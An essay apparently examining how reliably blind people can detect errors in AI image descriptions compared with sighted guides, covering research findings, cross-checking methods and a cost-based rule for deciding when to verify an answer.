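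The test used an older kind of recogniser that could only give one of 15 names or say "Don't know", so neither its accuracy nor the share of errors people caught carries over to a current assistant. In some ways errors were easy to notice, because participants knew which 15 items they had, held each one, and were looking for mistakes, and four of the 12 were legally blind with some useful sight. But the items included cans of Coke and Diet Coke, which feel identical.

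In daily life, many people don't look for errors at all. Hong and Kacorri also asked participants about the camera apps they already used. In nine of 20 cases, counting each person's use of each app separately, the person never verified the app's output. One participant said, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know."

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, ran a similar test with more recent models, including GPT-4o. They asked 15 blind people to point out anything false, speculative or a matter of opinion in descriptions of nine difficult images. When participants had only one description, they reported an average of 0.53 unreliable claims per image and rated the description's reliability at 5.78 out of 7. Across 45 such descriptions, they correctly picked out seven false statements. This can't be compared directly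 with the grocery test because it is a count rather than a share of all the false statements. Participants also had nothing to touch. They noticed far more when they could compare several descriptions.

Of the 24 claims they reported from single descriptions, they flagged 13 because the description lacked detail and only five because its wording sounded uncertain. But a detailed description can easily be false. In *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked several models from 2023 and 2024 to direct a blind person to an empty chair. GPT-4o sensibly used a table as a landmark, then warned of a wet-floor sign that didn't exist. The invented sign probably made the answer sound more careful.

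### What touch and context expose

*Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a study of blind people who design three-dimensional objects, says earlier research documents that blind users "cannot independently confirm whether AI outputs are accurate".

A wrong description is not always hard to notice. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people, who had many ways of checking their apps' output. One shakes cans, because beans and tomatoes sound different. Another heard an app describe a package as possibly an ice pop, felt it through the cellophane, and knew it was corn on the cob. A school employee asked Be My AI for the extension number on an office phone, rang it, and found it was wrong when the school counsellor answered. People also tried a second app or asked someone sighted, especially when the matter was important. They corrected some errors without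 any check, such as a web address ending in "dot corn".

An AI's error is likely to stay hidden when the user can't detect it by touch or hearing and the false description is plausible. The ice pop error met neither condition. But another person in the study had a work document with the date "10/01", meaning 10 January, and the app told them to complete the paperwork by 1 October. They had no way to check the date by touch, and 1 October was a plausible deadline.

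These interviews can't show how often checking works, because people can only describe the errors they found out about. The participants also mostly described using older apps. All 26 used Seeing AI, but only seven used Be My AI, which was new at the time of the interviews in autumn 2023.

Newer assistants may make context less useful as a check. One person told Alharbi and colleagues that in a bar they knew well, Be My AI listed brands the bar didn't sell. The person suspected it had recognised one tequila and guessed what was next to it. ChatGPT made the same kind of guess about the lift behind the wooden door.

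Someone visiting the bar for the first time would also expect to find several tequilas. If she and the model both rely on what bars usually stock, their agreement is almost no evidence of what this bar has. Her expectation is a check only if she knows something the model didn't use, as the regular customer did. An older app made a worse mistake when it called one participant's cat a rattlesnake, but nobody was likely to believe it. As models get better at guessing what is likely, they will probably make fewer errors, and people may notice a smaller share of those that remain.

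Context can also make a true description look false. The school employee doubted Be My AI when it described a vending machine in the staff room, having never come across one in a staff room. A colleague confirmed that it was there.

Dey and colleagues point out that people most need to judge an answer for themselves when they know least about the subject. One participant caught an AI's error in a measurement only because they already knew the field. The woman at the station is asking about the toilets because she has never been there before, so she has no earlier knowledge of the place to check the answer against.

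One way to notice a wrong description is to check it against a source that doesn't depend on the model's interpretation of the picture. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* scans the barcode on a can, then checks whether the AI's description agrees with it. This works well for cans, but not for things without barcodes, such as doors and staircases.

### Explaining the error away

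A user may have evidence against a description and still not conclude that it is wrong. The best illustration is a 2017 study, *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, in which MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues showed six blind Twitter users 14 posts with automatic captions, from software much less accurate than today's. Four of the captions were completely wrong, and the researchers had warned participants that this would happen.

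In one post, Hillary Clinton wrote that some people thought the country's best days were behind it, and promised to prove them wrong. The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a trick on a skateboard at night, after a warning that the software was not really confident. One participant decided that the caption would fit the post if the man was old. She had said that she only half trusted such captions and normally asked her daughter before sharing a picture, but she thought she would probably have shared this one.

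She had noticed the mismatch and invented a detail to explain it. That is sensible with most posts, since people do attach odd pictures to them, and sighted readers do the same. But a clue that a description is wrong won't help someone who can explain the clue away. The station has plenty of clues like this. If the assistant says there is a ramp ahead and she feels level ground with her cane, she may suppose that the ramp is a little further on.

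Users may also blame their own photography for the error. The six people interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* often blamed the lighting, the distance or the way they had held the camera. "It's garbage in, garbage out," said one. Some of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed had similar doubts about their pictures. Six interviews are too few to show how common self-blame is, and some of the six may also have taken part in the study by Dey and colleagues, which had two of the same authors and the same main recruitment route.

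Users who blame the photograph are often partly right, because blurred and badly framed pictures do cause errors. But a poor photograph explains only why the model couldn't read a label, not why it gave a definite answer instead of reporting that the label was unreadable, as a volunteer might have done with the same picture. Most apps give users little help in telling a bad picture from a bad interpretation. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a study of how picture quality affects product descriptions, notes that apps rarely offer a confidence rating or alternative descriptions.

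A user has to suspect an error before she can blame herself for it, so self-blame is different from failing to notice the error. If she thinks the camera angle caused the error, she will take another picture and go on trusting the assistant as much as before.

### Guides whose errors stay hidden

Guides can also make mistakes that the follower has no way of noticing. Sauerburger and Jones (1997), in *Corner to Corner*, studied how two deaf-blind people could get help crossing a street by holding up a card. One of the 31 helpers walked a deaf-blind person across on a red light, holding out her hand to stop the traffic.

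That guide was in the same danger as her follower, but her arm gave no warning because she was walking on flat ground at an ordinary pace, as she would have on green. The colour of a traffic light affects a guide's arm only if the guide notices it and stops. This follower couldn't hear the traffic either. A hearing follower might have caught the mistake by listening to the traffic, but she could also do that when using an AI.

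A guide can also move in a way that makes his signals useless. RNIB (2024), a British charity for blind people, quotes a deaf-blind woman whose guides have rushed her through crowds without explanation, which she compares to being dragged through a washing machine. If the guide swerves constantly, she can't tell from one swerve that he has just avoided a bin.

A blind person can't check a sighted guide's description of something distant, such as a sign across the concourse, any more easily than an AI's. The guide may hesitate, and he can walk closer and look again, but if he confidently misreads the sign, the mistake is as hard for her to notice as if her phone had made it.

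A blind person can't check a phone's reading of a sign or a passer-by's, so being unable to check gives her little reason to rely less on an AI than on a stranger. It matters more which of them is usually right, and nobody has adequately compared them on the same signs.

The premise about guides therefore holds for the ground the guide walks on, provided he moves at a pace the blind person can follow and she pays attention to his arm.

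### An assistant that can say it doesn't know

Developers could also make an AI's limits more obvious. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids, describes proposals for assistants that say when a picture is too dark, blurred or ambiguous, and hand over to a person when a task is beyond them. An assistant that did this reliably would give fewer false answers. It would also tell the user when to look for another source, as a guide does by saying, "I can't read that from here."

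But abstention doesn't help users notice the wrong answers that remain, because those answers passed the software's confidence threshold. The app in the grocery test said "Don't know" if its confidence in the best name was below 40%, or if it rated too many names as similarly likely. It did so in an average of 8.2 trials out of 30, and about a quarter of the names it eventually gave were still wrong.

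Participants in the test had to keep photographing each item until the app named it, and they usually turned the item round before trying again. This is sensible, and people at home probably do the same. But when the app does give a name, the user can't tell whether the new picture showed the label clearly or just happened to raise the app's confidence in a wrong guess. She may trust the answer more because she has seen that the app can answer "Don't know".

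An assistant could instead answer and state how likely the answer is to be right. MacLeod and colleagues tested ways of wording this in an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people. When a caption didn't fit the post, people trusted it slightly less if they were told the chance that the caption was wrong rather than the chance that it was right (1.8 against 2.0 on a three-point scale). The usefulness of either wording depends on how accurate the software's estimate is. In one example, the software gave a 98% chance that a picture of an alligator on a golf course showed a horse.

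An assistant that declines to answer too readily also causes problems. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrongly identified a free chair as occupied, gave no directions, and suggested sending more pictures. A traveller who often gets answers like this will stop asking or switch to an assistant that always answers.

So the premise about AI still applies when an assistant gives an answer, but not when it responds that it can't tell.

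### "The path ahead is clear"

Given these limits, the argument supports only the conclusion that, for the next few steps, the woman should rely less on an AI's description than on a guide whose arm she is holding. Holding his arm makes no difference to how far she should rely on his description of a sign across the concourse.

Suppose a guide is leading a blind woman down a corridor and tells her the path ahead is clear, but he has overlooked a litter bin. When he sees it or bumps into it a few steps later, his arm stops or swings to one side, and she follows it. His statement was false, but she was relying mainly on his arm, so she would have been just as safe if he had said nothing.

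If she is alone with her cane when an AI tells her the same thing, she can't check the description against the movement of a guide's arm. *Less Redundancy* (2025), which presents an experimental walking assistant, describes a case in which the assistant identified a distant vehicle, missed obstacles close by in the walker's path, and advised continuing straight. In the chair-finding tests by Li and colleagues, assessors judged that the models handled obstacles correctly in 62% to 84% of their answers. Newer models may do better, but the woman can't tell from the word "clear" whether hers has missed something.

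Whether she finds out in time depends on what it has missed.

| What is in the way | How she finds out with a guide | How she finds out with an AI and a cane |
|---|---|---|
| A litter bin | His arm stops or turns | Her cane hits it |
| A step down | His arm drops | Her cane drops over the edge |
| A wet patch of floor | He slows down or slips | She probably steps on it |
| A bracket at head height on her side | He tells her, if he notices it | She walks into it |
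| A bicycle crossing in front | He stops, if he notices it | She hears it, if it makes enough noise |

With the bin and the step, her cane reveals the AI's error about a second before it can hurt her, as long as she uses the cane exactly as she would have if the AI had said nothing. If "clear" encourages her to walk faster or sweep the cane less carefully, she gets less warning. The AI's error is most clearly worse than the guide's on the wet floor, because he would have reached the patch first and her cane may not detect it. The bracket could hurt her with either of them, since the guide can walk past it without touching it.

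"Clear" is also hard to check because it means that nothing is there, so she would have to search the whole path to confirm it. As with a guide, she would do better to ask the assistant what she will pass. If it says that there is a wall on her right all the way to the ramp, she can check for the wall with her cane within a step or two. Finding the wall doesn't prove that the corridor is empty, but if there is no wall, she knows not to trust what the assistant said about the path.

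## Learning how reliable an assistant is over time

If the woman at the station finds that the wall isn't there, she knows that one description was wrong, but not how often the assistant is wrong. Using it every day is a poor way to find out, because she misses some of its mistakes, and those she catches may have little to do with what she asks next.

### Getting to know a guide

Suppose a blind woman walks with the same friend every week. After a month or two, she knows that he always stops at stairs, forgets to mention kerbs when he is talking, and passes too close to lamp posts on her side. She can tell him about the lamp posts, and the next week he leaves more room. His habits also carry over to new places. If he stops at every staircase in her town, he will probably stop at the ones in a city that neither of them has visited.

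She can also make reasonable guesses about whether he can do things he has never done for her. If he can read the small print on a ticket, he can almost certainly read the platform number above the track.

A Be My AI user can correct the app during a conversation, but at the time of the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, the app didn't keep her instructions for later conversations, so the researchers had to ask participants to practise as if it did. An assistant with a better memory could keep its answers short if she prefers them that way, but it wouldn't be any better at reading signs.

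### Accuracy that varies in unexpected ways

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the common experience of a model answering one question correctly, then giving a confident wrong answer to one that looks similar. Users can't at first tell where a model is unreliable, so one that is good on average may still be hard to use well.

One such weak spot depends on the size of the photograph. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested how small a printed code could be before current models failed to read it. In a small image, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read half the codes when the letters were 4.2 pixels high. In the largest image, the letters had to be 12 pixels high for the same result, mainly because the service shrinks big photographs before the model receives them. An assistant that reads a ticket perfectly may therefore fail on a departure board in the corner of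 a large picture, and the user cannot tell that the shrinking caused the failure. The figures may differ in an app that resizes photographs itself.

Questions about position can also differ in difficulty even when they look equally easy. *CueClash* (2026) found that models tend to judge an object's position in three dimensions by where it appears in the flat picture. GPT-5.5 was right 96% of the time under one condition and 61% under another.

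People learn from a model's answers, but they can draw the wrong conclusions about what else it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer didn't change people's expectations. When it did, people could become overconfident about the largest models after seeing very little. Vafa and colleagues calculated that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it, because people trust it with questions it can't answer.

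The study used written questions, and its models are now old. People may also pay less attention to the pattern of errors than this account suggests. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), whether the AI failed on easy or hard tasks did not significantly affect how much people relied on it, although it did affect how well they expected it to perform.

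### Changes the user doesn't hear about

If a friend's eyesight gets worse, it usually does so slowly, and he will probably mention it. Be My AI sends its photographs to OpenAI, so the model that describes them can change without the user installing anything. Vohra and Xu point out that the companies can also change how they shrink photographs.

There is little evidence about how blind users experience changes in an assistant's reliability. One woman told Chen and colleagues that Be My AI had been "really bad at numbers in the beginning" but now seemed much better. If she is right, someone who stopped using it for numbers early on may still be asking neighbours to read their post. A change for the worse would be more dangerous, because users would go on trusting the assistant based on the record of a different model.

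### Why experience makes an assistant look better than it is

The error rate a user experiences is the assistant's true error rate multiplied by the share of errors she notices. The app in the Cornell diary study gave false information in response to 22% of answerable questions, and people in the grocery test noticed about 50% of errors. If both figures applied to one assistant, its user would think it was wrong about 11% of the time (0.22 × 0.5), half the true rate. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different systems. She may also doubt some correct answers, which would raise her estimate.

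A blind person will underestimate an assistant's error rate more on some tasks than on others, because some mistakes are harder to discover. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant misidentifies 10% of tins and misreads 30% of signs. She opens the tins, so she discovers nine in ten of those mistakes, but she discovers only one in ten of its mistakes with signs. She therefore sees it get 9% of tins and 3% of signs wrong. She will conclude that it is better with signs, although its error rate for them is three times as high.

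The Cornell diaries fit this pattern. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* reports that people who gave an answer a low trust rating had typically just acted on it or asked someone sighted. One participant asked whether a cheese had blue mould on it, and the app replied that it didn't. A friend who happened to be nearby saw the mould. If the participant had been alone, he would probably have counted the answer as correct.

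Another participant gradually stopped cross-checking as the app's answers kept turning out to be right. This is natural, but it lowers *d*. If a user who used to catch half of the errors now catches a quarter, the error rate she observes falls from 11% to 5.5%, and the app seems to have improved although it has not changed.

### How many correct answers are enough

Even if she checked every answer, she would need many of them to learn how reliable the assistant is. If the assistant is wrong with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, she can rule out any error rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

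After 30 correct answers and no mistakes, she can say only that the error rate is probably below 10%. An assistant that is wrong one time in ten would still answer 30 questions correctly about 4% of the time. A single mistake in those 30 answers would raise the limit to about 15%. To lower it to 1%, she would need 300 correct answers in a row. The Cornell participants used their app about twice a day, and at that rate 300 answers would take five months, during which the model might change.

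Researchers face the same limit when they check only a small sample. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) used a program to mark models' answers, then checked 25 of the answers it had passed. All 25 were correct, but Sánchez notes that up to roughly 13% of all the passed answers could still have been wrong.

The rule also assumes that the answers are independent and of the same kind. Thirty photographs of one tin are little more than a single test. Photographs of thirty different tins are a fair test of how well the assistant describes tins, but they don't set a limit on its error rate for signs.

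### Asking again and asking another model

A quicker check is to ask the assistant the same question several times. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong or incomplete, and she should look for another check. She learns much less if they match. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed results from 53 students who put difficult written questions to OpenAI models 50 times each. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The questions were graduate-level and GPT-4.1 is an old model, so a current assistant reading a tin should do far better. But a model that misreads a label because of the shape of a letter may make the same mistake every time.

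Asking "Are you sure?" is no better, because the assistant may back down from a correct answer, as ChatGPT did about the grapefruit spray. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro mostly stood by its answers when challenged, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was extremely likely to back down when told it was wrong.

A second model from another company seems more promising, but how much it helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong about 20% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, and both are right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, so the models agree in 68% of cases. When they agree, they are wrong 4/68, or about 6%, of the time.

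If the two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the chance that both are wrong is 0.2² + *r* × 0.2 × 0.8. With a correlation of 0.8, this comes to 0.04 + 0.128 = 16.8%. Each model is then wrong on its own only 3.2% of the time, so they disagree in 6.4% of cases and agree in 93.6%. The chance that an agreed answer is wrong is 16.8/93.6, or about 18%, which is hardly better than the 20% from asking one model.

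The correlation for blind people's photographs is unknown. Sánchez compared how models from six companies answered questions about documents. Whether one model got a question right had an average correlation of 0.43 with whether another did, or 0.21 with a different way of scoring. The table shows what these figures would mean for two models that are each wrong 20% of the time.

| Correlation of errors | How often the two agree | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
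|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 6% |
| 0.21 | 75% | 10% |
| 0.43 | 82% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 18% |

Even when a question has many possible answers, two models that are both wrong often give the same answer, so comparing them doesn't expose the error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

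All of these tests used text. With pictures, two models can also miss the same thing because the photograph they were both given leaves it out, as can an AI and a volunteer. She should therefore take a new photograph for the second model, preferably from another angle.

### Showing users where models differ

Comparing long descriptions by ear is hard, so Chen and colleagues built a tool that does it for the user. In *Surfacing Variations*, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each described nine difficult images three times, giving nine descriptions per image. Each of the 15 blind participants heard a single description for three of the images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and a combined version for the other three. The combined version used wording such as "marble or glass or wood" where descriptions differed, and added a summary of where the models agreed and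 disagreed. Participants had up to four minutes per image to report anything unreliable.

| What participants had | Unreliable claims reported per image | False statements correctly identified | False alarms | Reliability rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 7 | 5 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 2.24 | 42 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Combined version | 2.62 | 63 | 13 | 3.93 |

People did best with the combined version, identifying nine times as many false statements as with one description and raising fewer false alarms than with the list. But nine descriptions can contain more false statements than one, so people may not have caught a larger share of them. Eleven of the 15 participants liked the combined version's summary best, and 13 found the list too much to take in. The lower ratings were sensible because the images were chosen to be difficult. The study didn't include easy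 images, where the same loss of confidence might have been a mistake.

Inconsistency was participants' reason for 112 of the 118 claims they reported with the combined version. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. If all three models had made the same error, participants would have had no inconsistency to notice.

### Whether a model's stated confidence helps

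A user could also ask the assistant how sure it is. Vohra and Xu tested this with 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. They looked at the questions that a model got wrong when given the whole photograph but right when given it in overlapping pieces, which suggests that the detail had been lost. In about half of these cases, both Claude and Gemini models replied that they couldn't tell. They differed in the other half. The two Claude models gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 70 or more out of 100 in 5% and 9% of the cases, while the two Gemini models did so in 43% and 48%.

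So a low figure from those Claude models was a useful warning, but a high figure from those Gemini models was not reassuring. The researchers had also offered "The image does not show enough detail to tell" as one of the options. Without that option, someone who asks what a sign says may get a guess.

A model's stated confidence may mean little by itself. In Sánchez's chart-reading test, GPT-5.6-sol gave an average confidence of 97.9 and answered 97.1% of the questions correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average confidence of 97.8 but answered only 84.3% correctly. Choosing a newer or more accurate model doesn't guarantee that its confidence will match its accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on written questions and found that the most accurate model was not the one whose confidence best matched its accuracy, and that newer models weren't always an improvement.

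Small models, of the kind that might run on a phone, do worse. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) added simulated fog to photographs and asked five small models to choose which of four objects was inside a red box. In the thickest fog, the models did no better than chance, yet three of them gave an average confidence of 90% or more. Asking them to give low confidence if the image was unclear didn't help.

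Offering "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" as an answer did help. In fairly thick fog, the four models that had been confident on clear pictures chose it between 85% and 97% of the time. One of them chose "I don't know" only 53% of the time. When asked a yes-or-no question about whether the object was a particular thing, these four almost never used the option. A blind user could try asking "What is this, or is the picture too unclear to tell?" instead of "Is this the women's toilet?" Fauzan and Surya didn't test large models, so she would have to find out whether this works with her model.

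### Testing an assistant on things she already knows

A participant in *Surfacing Variations* noticed that the models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or round. He said that if he were holding the bottle, he could feel its shape and would then distrust the model that got it wrong. This is a known-answer test, in which a user asks about something she already knows to learn how often the assistant is wrong. She notices every mistake, so *d* is 100% and the error rate she experiences is the true rate for those questions.

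People already experiment in roughly this way. About 6% of the uses in the Cornell diaries were attempts to learn what the app could do. To get a usable error rate, the woman at the station would have to be more systematic. At home, she could photograph tins with braille labels, letters a friend has read to her, and objects she has placed to the left and right of a cup. She should start a new conversation for each one and leave the answer out of her question, since the assistant may just agree with her. She should score text, objects and positions separately, and repeat some tests every few months in case the model has changed.

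Some of the questions should have no answer in the picture. For example, she can photograph the blank side of a packet and ask for the expiry date. If the assistant gives a date, she knows that it sometimes guesses when it should decline.

A pair of similar things is a good test of the assistant even if the woman doesn't know which is which. In Hong and Kacorri's grocery test, one participant had an apricot and a mango drink in matching cans, and realised the app had made a mistake only when it called the second one apricot too. She can do the same with the toilet doors by photographing each one separately. If the assistant calls both the women's, at least one answer is wrong, but two different answers could still be the wrong way round.

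Tests at home can't tell her how often the assistant will make mistakes at a station she has never visited. Her tins are close to the camera, well lit and still, while the station's signs may be far away, backlit or blocked by a crowd. Practising at her local station would help, because she knows the platforms and can check the assistant's reading of the departure board against the announcements. But the new station may have a different kind of board, and she can't tell what the assistant leaves out there if she doesn't know what the place contains.

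She can still run a quick test when she arrives, by photographing a sign that a passer-by has just read to her. A wrong answer is much more informative than a right one. Suppose she thinks the assistant is equally likely to read this station's signs well, getting 5% wrong, or badly, getting 40% wrong (these figures are invented). One correct answer raises the chance that it reads them well from 50% to only 61%, but one wrong answer lowers it to 11%.

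## How far to rely: what a mistake costs and what can be checked

Suppose the woman at the station has tested her assistant on signs she knows and thinks it misreads about one in 20. She might reasonably rely on it to find a café but not to choose between two boxes of tablets. A mistake about the café would mean a short walk, and she can check for the smell of coffee at the door. Taking the wrong tablet could put her in hospital, and she may not be able to tell two strengths of the same tablet apart by touch.

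### A rule for when to check

Let *p* be the chance that a description is wrong, *L* the loss if she acts on it when it is wrong, *c* the cost of a check, and *d* the share of errors the check catches. If she acts without checking, her average loss is *p* × *L*. A check removes the share *d* of that loss, so it is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

After the check, a risk of *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* remains. If that outweighs the benefit of acting, she should not act on the description.

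She needs one unit for all of these amounts. Minutes work well because most checks take time. *L* is then the number of minutes she would give up to avoid the loss. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Shirt's colour | Tablet's strength | Clear road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the description is wrong (*p*) | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Loss if she acts on it (*L*) | 20 minutes | 10,000 minutes | 2,000,000 minutes |
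| Check | Call a volunteer | Ask a neighbour to read the box | Stand and listen |
| Cost of the check (*c*) | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Share of errors it catches (*d*) | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| What the check saves on average | 0.9 minutes | 475 minutes | 18,000 minutes |
| Risk that remains after it | 0.1 minutes | 25 minutes | 2,000 minutes |

Calling a volunteer about the shirt takes three minutes and saves less than one on average, so she should put it on without calling. Before a job interview, she might count a mistake as a loss of 1,000 minutes. The same call would then save her 45 minutes on average and be well worth making.

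Hildebrandt gives the example of a blind person holding two almost identical medicine boxes. A mistake could lose her 10,000 minutes, about a week in hospital, so it is well worth spending ten minutes to have a neighbour read the box. The neighbour might misread it too, which leaves an expected loss of 25 minutes. She should take the tablet if missing tonight's dose would be worse than that, but if it is for hay fever, she could wait until morning.

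The remaining risk depends heavily on which check she uses. If a second photograph with the same app catches only a fifth of the errors, it leaves a risk of 400 minutes. She could do better by putting a rubber band round the stronger box when the pharmacist hands her the boxes. She can then check it by touch in a second for as long as the box lasts.

She can apply the rule without knowing *p* precisely, because a check is worthwhile whenever the error rate exceeds *c* / (*d* × *L*). That threshold is about one in six for the shirt and about one in 950 for the tablet. She would need thousands of correct answers to show that an assistant misreads fewer than one box in 950, so she should check the tablet whichever app she uses.

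The rule leaves out some effects of checking. A check can wrongly contradict a correct description, which makes checking less worthwhile. It can also make a risky action safe enough to take. Without the neighbour, the risk from the tablet is 500 minutes, and she might sensibly decide not to take it.

### Why a clear road is different

The loss in the last column assumes that one in ten crossings on a false "clear" kills her and takes away 40 years of life, or about 20 million minutes. Listening saves far more time than it takes, so she should certainly listen. But the expected loss that remains is 2,000 minutes, and crossing now saves her perhaps two. Under the rule, she should not rely on an assistant's report that the road is clear when deciding to cross, even if she can't hear a car.

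She also has very little time to check the description. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres a second. If the assistant takes three seconds to answer and she takes six to cross, the description has to stay accurate for nine seconds. A car that reaches her at the end of that time was 125 metres away when the camera took the picture. If she calls a volunteer to confirm the answer, the volunteer will see the road a minute later, which doesn't help her decide whether to cross now. She can take as long as she likes to check the shirt or the tablet, because neither will change in the meantime.

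A better model wouldn't easily solve this. With these figures, the remaining risk falls to two minutes only if the assistant is wrong less than once in 100,000 times. As a rule, *n* correct answers in a row show an error rate below about 3/*n*, so she would need 300,000 correct answers in a row to confirm this, which would take 82 years at ten crossings a day.

A trained blind traveller can still cross roads without relying on an AI assistant. At a junction with lights, she waits until she hears the traffic alongside her move off. She can also check routes before she leaves home and choose one with an audible signal.

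If the assistant instead says a car is coming, she can act on it at once. If the warning is false, she loses a few seconds at the kerb, much as she does when a guide dog wrongly refuses to go forward. So she can rely on the assistant's warnings without relying on it when it tells her the road is clear, as long as she doesn't take its silence to mean the road is clear.

### What blind people already do

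Many blind people already vary their checks in this way. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* double-checks medicine but doesn't care whether a can is Coke or Pepsi. Another will "hang up and call" a human volunteer if the AI behaves oddly with a document or money.

The participant who double-checks medicine also photographs an object three or four times from different angles and believes it is a bottle if the AI says "bottle" three times. That is a reasonable way to identify a bottle, but it would be a weak check on a tablet's strength.

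The loss from a mistake can be social as well as physical. Alharbi and colleagues cite earlier research in which blind people worried about apps mislabelling toilet signs in unfamiliar places, because of the stigma of walking into the wrong toilet. How much that stigma matters varies from person to person, so the woman at the station has to set *L* for herself.

In walking interviews by Puri, Annan and Romero, people preferred human help in complex areas, but many were willing to use AI guidance if someone could ensure it was reliable. They asked for short, practical facts, such as the type of door or the position of a handrail. These are also easier to check than a long description, because the person can feel for the rail.

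### The American Foundation for the Blind's survey

*The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,735 American adults, conducted for the American Foundation for the Blind between July and October 2025. All used AI at least occasionally. Of the participants, 1,070 had disabilities, and 368 of these were blind or had low vision. Participants could answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language.

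In a follow-up report in *Innovation for Access* (August 2026), Hanuschock and Silverman analysed the answers of 622 people who used AI to describe pictures or read text. Of the 290 blind and low-vision users, 61 (21%) said a mistake had hurt them, compared with 29 of the 332 sighted users (about 9%). Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind users can't confirm a description by looking, and that some use descriptions when more is at stake.

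Blind and low-vision users also had far more chances to meet a harmful mistake, because about half of them got descriptions at least once a day, compared with 9% of the sighted users. They may even be harmed less often per description. Some of the harms may have been minor, since the question reported in the American Foundation for the Blind's *Harms of AI in Various Contexts* covered mistakes that had hurt people "or made their life harder". But people could report only the mistakes they had discovered.

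One participant asked an AI for the directions on a tube of skin medication, and it replied, "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day." The participant recognised the mistake because the tube contained no tablets, and decided to confirm such things with a human in future. If the AI had said to apply the medication four times a day instead of twice, the participant would probably have had no reason to doubt it.

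Another participant used AI to help with tax forms that a screen reader couldn't read. The AI gave incorrect information that would have led to serious filing mistakes, but the participant checked with a human first. Because the mistakes would have been serious, the check was worth making even if the AI was usually right about tax.

The survey also suggests that blind people overlook some errors. Among users of AI descriptions, 59% of disabled people and 52% of nondisabled people called them mostly accurate. For automatic captions, the figures were 50% and 59%. The American Foundation for the Blind infers that disabled people detect caption errors better than description errors. That is plausible, since most of the disabled caption users could hear. But the two groups may also have used descriptions for different things, and a description of a clearly printed letter will be more accurate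 than one of a crowd's mood.

These percentages don't apply to all blind people. The survey included only AI users, 72% of whom had at least a bachelor's degree. Only about a tenth of the whole sample was over 65, although sight loss is most common in old age.

### Warnings from makers and advice from organisations

The makers' warnings against using Guided Vision as a mobility aid, or Be My AI to read medicine doses, are mostly consistent with the rule, since a mistake in either case could cause serious harm.

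But such warnings don't account for the checks a person has. Someone with two boxes of tablets and no neighbour awake could use Be My AI to make a first guess, then leave the tablets until a pharmacist can confirm it. She would use the app on medicine without relying on it. A warning for millions of users has to be simpler than that, and a company can't know what checks each of them has.

Hanuschock and Silverman ask developers to give users "appropriate expectations of model capability" so that users don't rely too heavily on AI for transport safety or medical information. This would help more than a general warning that the AI can make mistakes. A user who knows how often an app misreads small print can judge whether that is often enough to make checking worthwhile.

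Chamberlain's advice to keep using the cane while guided applies even more strongly to a traveller who is listening to an AI assistant as she walks. *Efficacy of electronic travel aids for the blind and visually impaired* likewise describes most electronic aids as secondary, used alongside a cane or a guide dog.

### The case against too much caution

A blind person who received 20 descriptions a day and took three minutes to check each one would spend an hour a day on checks, mostly to confirm the colour of socks and the contents of tins. Under the rule, checking everything is also a mistake, because many of those checks take more trouble than they save.

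Checking a description can also reduce privacy. For example, getting a second opinion on a bank statement means showing it to somebody. Hanuschock and Silverman asked people whether they would prefer an AI or a human to read sensitive information. If the AI didn't save or share the images, 60% preferred it. Only 17% of disabled users preferred the AI if it shared the images with a technology company. So an AI that runs on the phone may be more private than a human reader, but many people would prefer a trusted friend to an app that sends the picture away.

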